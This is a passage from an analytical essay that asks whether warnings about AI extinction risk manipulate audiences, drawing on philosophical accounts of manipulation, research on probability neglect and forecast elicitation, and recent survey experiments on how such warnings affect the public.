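Noggle's definition depends on there being an ideal level of fear, but people disagree about how frightened one should be of AI. The standard could be how much fear is really appropriate, how much the listener thinks is appropriate, or how much the speaker thinks is appropriate for the listener. Noggle considers all three and chooses the speaker's standard.

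Noggle gives two reasons. The first is a parallel with lying. Someone who sincerely preaches that the Earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying, and he thinks that someone who sincerely spreads an unwarranted fear likewise isn't manipulating. The second is that people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. They can know whether they are trying to lead someone astray even if they don't know what the right path is.

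Noggle holds that if someone describes starving children in vivid detail because he thinks his listener cares too little about them, he is engaged in moral persuasion, even though the description appeals to emotion. A sincere racist who stirs up fear of another race isn't manipulating anyone either, in Noggle's view, though he may be doing something worse.

Jason Hanna defends an objective standard, on which a speaker can manipulate people without realising it if he makes their beliefs or feelings worse than they would otherwise be. The choice of standard matters a great deal for the speech at the public meeting, because the same words could be manipulative on one standard but not on another, depending on the speaker's opinion and the facts.

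| | The danger warrants the fear | The danger does not warrant the fear |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker thinks the fear is warranted | Not manipulation by either standard | Manipulation by the objective standard only |
| The speaker thinks the fear is excessive | Manipulation by the speaker's standard only | Manipulation by both standards |

Most of the dispute over sincere alarm concerns the top row. Suppose the campaigner believes in his 10 per cent and the true figure, if anyone could know it, is one in a million. He is merely mistaken by Noggle's standard, but he has manipulated his audience by Hanna's. In the lower left-hand cell, a cynic who thinks the danger is trivial frightens people for money and happens to leave them as afraid as they should be. He seems as guilty as a man who tells what he thinks is a lie and later learns it was true.

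Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, makes the fullest case against the speaker's standard. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student because he sincerely thinks it ideal for her to fear his own group and obey without thinking. By Noggle's standard, the principal isn't manipulating her. An egotist called Egon never manipulates anyone by that standard either, because he believes that other people's minds are in an ideal state when they serve his interests. The standard can also wrongly count decent treatment as manipulation. If the principal treats the student respectfully one day out of professional habit, the standard implies that he is manipulating her, because he is moving her away from what he considers her ideal state.

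Egon is an extreme case, but Werner's point also applies to ordinary people. The more self-interest distorts someone's view of what others ought to feel, the less often he will count as a manipulator under Noggle's definition, though most people would suspect him more. A campaigner whose income and friendships depend on alarm may convince himself that no amount of alarm is too much. He would be sincere, and he would not count as a manipulator by the speaker's standard, partly because he had deceived himself.

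Barnhill later published a second version of the guilt trip, which Klenk quotes. Janice is now going to New York, and her father sincerely believes that it is too dangerous and that she ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. He still seems to be manipulating her.

The objective standard has its own problems. Werner finds it hard to accept that two people could reflect carefully, agree on how one of them ought to feel, and still be manipulator and victim. There may also be no fact about exactly how much fear a situation deserves. With AI, people dispute even the probability. A listener who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 will think the campaigner's speech far too frightening, and one who puts it at 50 per cent may think it too mild. If they use the objective standard to decide whether the speech is manipulative, they will only repeat their disagreement about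 the danger.

In 2018 Noggle proposed using the speaker's standard to judge whether a person was guilty of acting manipulatively, and an objective one to guide public policy, such as whether doctors may steer patients by the way they present a choice. Werner objects that this would split the concept into two unconnected parts. Using both standards still seems sensible for public warnings, because accusing the campaigner personally means accusing him of bad faith, which requires evidence about what he believes, but his motives don't matter to whether the public has been badly informed.

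The speaker's standard is also hard to apply to organisations. Dozens of people may work on a campaign advertisement, and Noggle asks whose opinion counts when they disagree. If the writer of a video believes the danger is grave, the presenter has no view and the funder thinks the script exaggerates, there is no single set of beliefs to judge the video against.

### Reasons and carelessness

Several recent accounts define manipulation by its effect on how people respond to reasons. Moti Gorin describes it as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo (2025) describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. On his view, manipulators use their victims' reasoning rather than switching it off, as Iago uses Othello's ability to draw conclusions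 from a handkerchief.

On Renzo's definition, people can be manipulated into doing something sensible. Suppose the petition deserves support because it would reduce the risk, but the campaigner designs his speech so that listeners will sign because they can't stop thinking about the dying child. His listeners would then do the right thing for the wrong reason. The hardest question for these accounts is which reasons count, since people have both moral and selfish reasons and don't know about all of them. The choice between the speaker's view and the facts therefore comes up again.

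Klenk thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to care about. On his account, a person manipulates someone when he uses a method to get her to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals whatever reasons she has for it. A manipulator would keep using a method that worked even if it didn't help his listener see her reasons, whereas someone trying to persuade her would drop it.

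Klenk applies this to a politician who doesn't care about the environment but discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters reasoned well from true premises, so Noggle's definition doesn't obviously apply. Klenk counts her as a manipulator because she would have used bad arguments just as readily. Many people would call her only a hypocrite, since the voters got sound reasons. But the case shows that a selfish motive is different from a careless method. Klenk also describes a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine. The marketer doesn't have to care about the welfare of everyone who walks past to avoid manipulating them. By the same reasoning, an AI company that profits from a warning doesn't manipulate the public merely by profiting.

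We can criticise sincere people for carelessness without knowing the true probability. Imagine the campaigner tries 20 versions of his speech on sample audiences and keeps the one that brings in the most signatures, without asking whether it helps anyone understand the danger. He believes the danger is real and that people should be at least as frightened as the speech makes them. He is counselling them by Noggle's standard but manipulating them by Klenk's. If he had dropped an effective version because it left people confused about the evidence, Klenk would have much less to object to.

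A drawback of Klenk's account is that it makes manipulation very common. Parents who use a silly voice to get a toddler into the bath are usually not trying to reveal the reasons for being clean. Klenk accepts that they manipulate the child but says there is often nothing wrong with that. So a sincere campaigner might manipulate people in Klenk's sense, but that alone would not show that he should have acted differently.

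### Fear and framing

A speaker can misuse fear by making it stronger than the danger warrants, or by attaching a reasonable fear to a decision that it doesn't bear on, as Jack does with Jill's job.

Good health warnings avoid both faults. Many smokers know the statistics but fear smoking too little, and a picture of a diseased lung may make their fear more proportionate to the danger. The fear is also directly relevant to the decision, because quitting lowers the smoker's risk. Noggle says much the same of campaigns against texting while driving, and he thinks it implausible that Churchill's wartime speeches were manipulative just because they stirred emotions.

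People who warn about AI often think the public is not frightened enough, and see themselves as doing what the health campaigners do. The comparison assumes that they are right about the size of the danger, but estimates for AI differ by factors of thousands, whereas doctors have overwhelming evidence about smoking. It also assumes that the action would help. If the petition would hardly change the risk, even a well-founded fear of AI is a poor guide to whether to sign it. A speaker who knew this and relied on the fear anyway would be doing what Jack does.

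The political theorist Keith Dowding offers a different test, which Noggle summarises. An appeal to emotion is not manipulative if the speaker feels the emotion and the same thing causes it in both speaker and listener. A politician fails the test if he is afraid that immigrants will vote for the other party but tells voters to fear them as criminals. An official would also fail if she worried that a rival country was ahead in AI but talked to the public only about extinction. Meeting Dowding's conditions is enough to show that an appeal isn't manipulative, but failing them doesn't show that it is. For example, an experienced surgeon may no longer fear smoking-related disease but still have good reasons to frighten a patient about it.

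People often defend emotional wording by arguing that choosing a frame on purpose can't be manipulative, since nobody can avoid framing. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death, and even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Likewise, a campaigner who announces a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone could have announced a 90 per cent chance that it won't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that passengers are bound to bump into one another. He sees a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, no one is entitled to exploit non-rational influence just because people can't escape it entirely.

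The reply succeeds against the general defence, although the surgeon has to say something, whereas the passenger could have kept still. She can still control why she picks one wording over another. If she gives both figures, starting with the one her patients understand better, she has chosen a frame deliberately without pressuring anyone. The campaigner can do the same by giving both figures and saying where they come from.

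### Can a good cause excuse it?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which Irving, an FBI interrogator, manipulates Tonya, a captured terrorist, into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. Hardly anyone would say he should have let it explode. On one view, the manipulation counted against his action, but the lives he saved outweighed it. On another, the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't apply to such a case. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She holds that manipulation is sometimes innocent, as in a stage play, and is otherwise a wrong that a good enough cause can outweigh.

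Philosophers also differ over what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. Harm to the victim can't be the full explanation, because a person can object to being manipulated for her own good. Many say that manipulation undermines her autonomy, or that it treats her as a device to operate rather than someone to reason with. If other considerations outweigh the wrong without removing it, the manipulator still has reason to use an honest method when one is available.

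Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone could claim the interrogator's excuse, but the cases differ. The interrogator knows that there is a bomb, and Tonya put it there, while the people at a public meeting have done nothing and could be given the evidence. The excuse also has no natural limit. If the stakes are large enough, even a tiny chance that a deception would help could seem to justify it, just as a tiny chance of a huge reward seemed to justify Pascal's handing over his wallet.

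### Signs an observer could look for

Noggle admits that his definition makes manipulation hard to detect, because an observer would need to know what the speaker believes, what he thinks others should feel and what effect he expects to have. Still, an outsider could collect some evidence by looking for the following signs, which are inferred from the philosophers' definitions. The philosophers do not propose them as tests, and none is conclusive.

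1. The effect disappears when the audience learns the technique. This is a sign of covert influence. An experimenter could show one group the campaigner's speech alone and another the speech with a note explaining why he chose the dying child. If only the first group wants to sign, the persuasion depended on people not noticing something. If both do, he may still have used trickery or pressure, since Janice gave in to a guilt trip that she could see.

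2. The effect stays the same whatever probability the speaker states. This is a sign that the message isn't giving people reasons, and it bears on trickery and on the accounts of Gorin, Renzo and Klenk. The experimenter should include a chance so small that the speaker himself would not think it justified the action, because 10 per cent and 1 per cent might both be good grounds for signing. Listeners may also ignore the number through no fault of the speaker's, so one would want to know whether he expected them to.

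3. The speaker says something different in private. By Noggle's standard this is the most direct evidence, because it shows what the speaker thinks people should believe and feel. A campaigner who says 10 per cent on stage and 1 per cent to his friends is trying to lead his audience astray. So is an executive who soothes the public while privately expecting disaster, which is what Coxon alleged of senior people in the AI industry. Consistency shows only that a speaker is sincere, and he may still be careless or wrong.

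4. The speaker leaves out evidence against his case. A person who wants listeners to see their reasons will tell them where a figure came from, who disputes it and what would change his mind. This bears most on Klenk's account and on Mills's. An omission means little in a 30-second advertisement and much more in an hour's talk, especially if the speaker has been told about the evidence and continues to leave it out. He can also present only the weakest objections in order to look fair.

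5. Refusing costs the listener something that the speaker controls. This is the sign of pressure. One could look at what happens to people who decline to sign: whether the speaker answers their questions, or shames them in front of their neighbours. A listener who stays unconvinced and leaves on good terms has not been under much pressure, however frightening the speech was.

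## Do small chances of disaster distort people's judgement?

The complaint that AI warnings work by fear assumes that people who picture a terrible outcome stop caring how likely it is. If that were true, a warning about the end of the world would get much the same response whether the speaker put its probability at 10 per cent or at one in a million. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this tendency probability neglect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans had stopped flying, he argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little thought to its likelihood.

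Sunstein accepts that people usually worry more when a danger is more likely, but argues that when their emotions are strong, even a large difference in probability changes their behaviour far less than it should. He adds that well-meaning politicians can exploit this as easily as selfish ones.

### Electric shocks and arsenic

The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked some people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others to imagine one with some chance of losing $20. Each person said how much they would pay to avoid the risk. The researchers told some participants that the chance was 1 per cent and others 99 per cent.

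| | 1 per cent chance | 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the $20 penalty | $0.20 | $19.80 |
| Median price to avoid the penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Median price to avoid the shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the higher risk of the penalty as to avoid the lower risk, but less than one and a half times as much when the risk was of a shock.

Fear may not be the whole explanation. A $20 penalty is already in dollars, so anyone can work out that a 1 per cent chance of it is worth very little. A shock has no obvious price, and people who saw only one probability had nothing to compare it with, so some may not have known how to value it in dollars. But Rottenstreich and Hsee found a related pattern when people chose between two prizes and didn't have to name a price. People preferred the less emotional prize when they were certain to get whichever they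 picked, and the more emotional one when the chance of winning was low.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people wanted the same payment to accept an electric shock whether the chance of getting it was 1 per cent or 100 per cent. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries whose outcomes were real electric shocks. They gave small probabilities too much weight, but by about as much as people do when they stand to lose money. So people neglected probability most when they put a dollar value on a shock, and this neglect seems largely to disappear when they compare one chance of a shock with another.

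Sunstein also ran his own experiment, asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in their drinking water. Each student saw one of two risks, and read either a plain description or one that called the cancer "very gruesome and intensely painful" and said it eats away at the internal organs.

| Cancer risk removed | Plain description, mean price | Vivid description, mean price |
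|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

Sunstein predicted that the size of the risk would matter less to students who read the vivid description. When the risk was ten times higher, the average amount they would pay rose by 81 per cent, compared with 173 per cent for the other students. This fits his prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. The vivid wording's effect on the amount overall was not significant either. His firmer finding is that a tenfold increase in the risk only about doubled what the students as a whole would pay. Even those who read the plain description were not very sensitive to probability.

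Sunstein cites other research suggesting that feelings respond to probability less than decisions do. In some studies, people waited through a countdown for a possible shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a more intense shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference. In another study, the prices people said they would pay for risky investments reflected the chances of gain and loss, but their reported worry hardly did. An audience equally frightened by a 1 per cent danger and a 10 per cent one may therefore still make different decisions about them.

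### How people weight a small chance

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the standard mathematical description of these distortions, which they called prospect theory. They wanted to explain, among other things, why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy. In their theory, people don't multiply the value of an outcome by its probability p. They multiply it by a decision weight w(p), which in the 1992 version is

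w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ (gamma) were 1, the weight would equal the probability, but Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses. The weight of a 1 per cent chance is then 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.0417 / 1.0508, or about 0.040. People thus treat a 1 per cent chance of a loss roughly as someone who followed expected value would treat a 4 per cent chance.

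| Stated probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 120 |
| 1 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent |

The formula describes choices between ordinary gambles and is a weak guide to chances as small as one in a million. But it shows how one person can both exaggerate small chances and understate the differences between them. When the probability rises a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, the weight given to it rises only about 116 times.

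If money losses hurt in proportion to their size, the formula predicts that people in the shock experiment would pay about $0.80 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of the $20 penalty and $18.90 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. The actual prices, $1 and $18, are close. The prices for the shock follow a very different pattern, and ordinary probability weighting can't explain them if they reflect how people think about shocks.

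This distortion is modest for someone who hears Hubinger's forecast of more than 10 per cent. Treating 10 per cent as 17 per cent is a much smaller error than believing the wrong expert would be. The weights also describe people's decisions rather than their beliefs, so someone who gives a 1 per cent chance four times the weight it should have may still know that it is 1 per cent.

In experiments like these, the researchers state the probability as a fact, which nobody can do for AI. Sunstein himself says that people who cannot assign a probability might do well to focus on the worst case. A listener who reacts the same way to "1 per cent" and "10 per cent" from a campaigner may be neglecting probability, or may have decided that the campaigner doesn't know the true figure.

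### Disasters that people ignore

People tend to overweight a rare event when somebody tells them the odds. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people tend to underweight it when they learn the odds by experience, partly because small samples often leave rare events out. If a gamble has a 1 per cent chance of a bad result, someone who tries it ten times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that result.

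Sunstein reports that people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no flood recently. After an earthquake, more people insure against earthquakes, and then the number falls steadily as memories fade. Nobody has lived through a human extinction, so people who judge by experience will give it little weight, whatever its real probability.

Even when people know the odds, many refuse to insure against unlikely disasters. Gary McClelland and colleagues found in 1993 that people tended either to treat such risks as zero and offer little or nothing for insurance, or to offer much more than the expected loss. The average offer can therefore suggest that people slightly overrate a risk when some ignore it and others greatly overrate it. If the public responds to AI in a similar way, campaigners and sceptics could each find many people who seem to confirm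 their view of how people judge unlikely dangers.

In 2001 Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The average price was the same for all three. People who see only one of these numbers probably read it as just "tiny". Comparison only partly solves the problem. Sunstein cites a study of serious road injuries in which the same people considered reductions in risk of 4 in 100,000 and 12 in 100,000. They would pay only 20 per cent more for the larger reduction, although it was three times as big.

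These findings weaken the premise that people ignore probability because the stakes are vivid. People are commonly insensitive to small numbers even without vivid stakes, and this often leads them to do too little. In one survey, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip (1 in 4 million), and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1 in 100.

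Ignoring a very small risk on a single trip is unlikely to harm one person. But a government shouldn't ignore small risks that many people face, because a 1 in 500,000 risk of death across 200 million people means 400 expected deaths.

### What fear appeals do

Because people ignore many real dangers, Sunstein thinks officials who want the public to take a genuine risk more seriously should describe the worst case rather than quote statistics. This advice would trouble critics of AI warnings. Such messages are fear appeals, as are many health warnings about smoking.

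Several findings suggest that alarming information influences people more than reassuring information. When people discuss an unlikely risk, they become more concerned about it even if most of what they hear is trustworthy reassurance. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting assessments of a danger, one from government and one from industry. They put more weight on the more alarming assessment, whichever source it came from. If this carries over to AI, an evenly balanced debate between someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 will leave the audience nearer to 10 per cent.

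Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that tends not to. When the risk was identical, people found the nuclear waste much more threatening and were much more willing to act against it. Outrage affected their reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. Blame may explain some of this. People can reasonably be angrier about a risk that a company imposes on them than about a natural one, but their anger is a poor guide to how likely they are to get cancer.

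In 2000 Kim Witte and Mike Allen pooled the research on fear appeals in public health and concluded that strong fear changes behaviour most when the message also convinces people that they can protect themselves effectively. When the message doesn't do this, strong fear tends to make people defensive, and they may deny the danger or stop listening. Sunstein likewise notes that people sometimes treat a risk as insignificant to escape the anxiety of thinking about it.

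A smoker can protect himself by quitting, but an ordinary person who hears a warning about AI can do little more than sign a petition or write to a politician. A warning that suggests such a step will probably be more persuasive whether or not the step works, because doing something relieves fear.

### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

The most striking evidence about extinction forecasts concerns how researchers ask for them. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5 per cent. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent among the tournament's superforecasters and 3 per cent among its experts.

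The Institute then went back to people from the same sample. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the follow-up in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). This time the researchers gave respondents a list of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked respondents to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

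| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5 per cent | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2 per cent | 1 in 30 million |

The estimated chance of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people alive, that reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. Judged by expected value, these people first rated AI as one of the gravest dangers in the world and then as less deadly than bee stings.

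The researchers had changed several things at once. They asked people a second time, requested odds instead of percentages, and gave examples, many of them of rare events. Readers of the Institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, disagreed about which change mattered. One thought the examples had lowered the answers. Another pointed out that people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for things like elections, so the format alone might suggest a different range. They proposed a better test, in which some people would answer in percentages after seeing lightning listed as a 0.0003 per cent risk, and others would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

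A later survey by the Institute suggests that the examples at least partly shaped people's answers. When the researchers removed the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger said that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they were using the list as a scale from "likely" to "hardly possible", their answer depended on where the list ended. The medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are only a little beyond the example of the president.

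Percentages have the same fault in the other direction, because a person who thinks in whole numbers can't go below 1 per cent without saying zero. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was about 15 per cent. Karger recalled an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for her estimate. As he remembered it, she said she had to be an optimist, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15 per cent, which is high for an optimistic estimate of a disaster.

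The lower figures are not necessarily what people really believe. Examples of rare events can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she revised her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure, he said, is around 1 in 50,000. This was only one guess, but the example made it more accurate. Researchers can check answers about stings against death records, but they have no similar check for extinction. They can show that the format changes people's answers about extinction, but not which format makes those answers more accurate.

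When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the Institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on both, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimate a hundredfold, their 3 per cent would become 1 in 3,300. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, acknowledges that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events.

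The Institute has been looking for better ways to ask people about very unlikely events. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) explains that people mostly treat such an event as if it could not happen, but overestimate its probability when asked to think about it. Surveys about extinction therefore tend to produce the exaggeration they are meant to measure. The plans in the post included asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, and testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. By the time of Karger's interview, a project led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not yet know whether that result would hold up.

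Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001 per cent from 0.000001 per cent, governments should treat the lower forecast as if it were the higher one. A reader of the Institute's plans replied that the errors are probably mostly overestimates, because people seldom think about chances as small as 0.000001 per cent and tend to say 0.001 per cent when they mean something far smaller. On that view, the policy would further inflate forecasts that already tend to be too high.

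### Choosing how to state the chance

The campaigner at the public meeting said that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years. If the danger were spread evenly over the decade, he could just as accurately have said that the chance is about 1 per cent a year, or 1 in 35,000 a day. The survey on seat belts suggests that many people would dismiss the daily figure, so an opponent who wanted them to do so could quote it without saying anything false.

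Speakers who present a small probability of disaster owe the audience a reason for the format they choose. The format should help people tell a larger risk from a smaller one, and getting the response the speaker wants is not a good reason to use it. If audiences are equally alarmed, or equally bored, whatever the probability, the speaker should try another format.

Some ways of presenting small probabilities help people judge them. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people could distinguish between small probabilities when they had a good deal of information about comparable risks, and other researchers have had some success with visual aids. In Sandman's work, comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced the effect of outrage, but that effect was still about as large as the effect of a 2,000-fold difference in the danger. Sunstein concludes that counteracting a strong emotion takes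 a great deal of careful explanation.

Speakers also need to defend their choice of comparison. A 1 per cent chance of extinction looks small next to the chance of rolling a five, but intolerable next to Price's figure of one serious accident in 10 million flights. A speaker who wants to inform people can give both comparisons.

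## What do extinction warnings do to the people who hear them?

Since 2024, researchers have tested warnings about AI on online panels, machine-learning specialists and the audience at a public lecture. These studies are closer to a campaigner's speech than the studies of electric shocks and arsenic are. They suggest that extinction warnings make people see the danger as somewhat greater, but that warnings about threats to jobs and children are more likely to move people to act.

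### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is causing now, such as spreading false information and reproducing prejudice. The *Nature* editorial that Price answered urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" for this reason. The objection is relevant to the charge of manipulation because Noggle counts attention among the things a manipulator can influence. If a company's managers talked about extinction to distract the public from harm they knew their software was causing, they would be manipulating the public even if everything they said about extinction were true.

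In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few lines of text under it. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

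They then asked people whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be. If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, those who had just read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
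|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

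The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The third experiment also asked this on a ten-point scale, where the increase was not significant after the correction. Ratings of present harms mostly stayed level or rose. The one sign that the warnings distracted people from those harms was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That claim is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better.

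Sympathy for the doomers does not explain Hoes's result, since she called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* expresses annoyance at that phrase but otherwise welcomes her finding.

Surprisingly, participants rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if it happened, about as high as that of present harms. The question may be at fault, because a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to rate extinction as thousands of times worse than biased hiring. But a small-probability argument works only on people who think the stakes are immense, and these ratings are no evidence that the participants did.

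The experiments have two other limits. People answered right after reading a few headlines, so the results don't show what months of such headlines would do. They could also rate every risk as high, whereas newspapers have limited space and must choose which risks to feature.

Many critics worry more about institutions than about individual readers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned against letting exaggerated fears for human existence distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals, but doesn't show how the warnings affect funding and regulation.

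Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess the argument that extinction talk distracts institutions from present harms. On their reconstruction, it does so by attracting investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leading companies and politicians to concentrate on future AI. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment has soared but find no evidence that extinction talk caused it. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems.

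Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which funds extinction warnings, but readers can check the argument for themselves. It shows that critics haven't proved the institutional claim, which could still be true. A researcher might test that claim by comparing legislatures in places where ChatGPT arrived at the same time but politicians heard different amounts about extinction.

### Do they make people act?

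In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages about AI would get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 people 15 random sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least.

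Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the worst theme in every group.

A forced choice ranks messages without showing whether any of them works. Someone who would sign all six petitions still has to call one message the least compelling, and so does someone who would sign none. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to sign a real petition. Each theme had three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down the average. This happened to mental health, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, which means people picked the other two as best about as often as worst.

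All four authors work for campaigning or policy organisations. They believe AI might cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction messages look weak. But they have an interest in showing that a campaign can succeed with the right theme, and they advise campaigners to start with nearer harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction did badly in their message test: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. Avoidance of death fits their own results poorly, because weapons of mass destruction also kill people and did better than extinction. People in their focus groups also repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed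 themselves after talking to chatbots when the discussion was about children. A simpler explanation is that respondents thought extinction was unlikely and gave it less weight, which would be consistent with expected-value reasoning. We can't tell, because respondents in the message test weren't asked how likely they thought extinction was.

If the ranking is right, someone who only wanted signatures would do better to warn people about their children or their jobs than about extinction. That is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings are especially good at stopping people from thinking. Some people may still use these warnings to try to manipulate others, even if they do it badly. The average could also hide a minority who find the message overwhelming. And a theme can attract attention without leading to action, as the millions of views for a video with "murder" in its title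 suggest.

According to *Paper Summary*, media items in an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people also made participants more aware that AI might cause extinction, but the share who wanted the military involved in AI development did not rise.

Warnings about extinction may be more persuasive when they follow other concerns about AI. In July and August 2026, the commercial research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moving on to the Hugging Face attack, and leaving catastrophe until last. A speaker could use this order honestly, since the Hugging Face attack is some evidence about what later systems might do. But if listeners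 accept the final warning because they are already angry about issues such as data centres, the speaker has persuaded them with something that isn't evidence for it.

### An evening at Harvard

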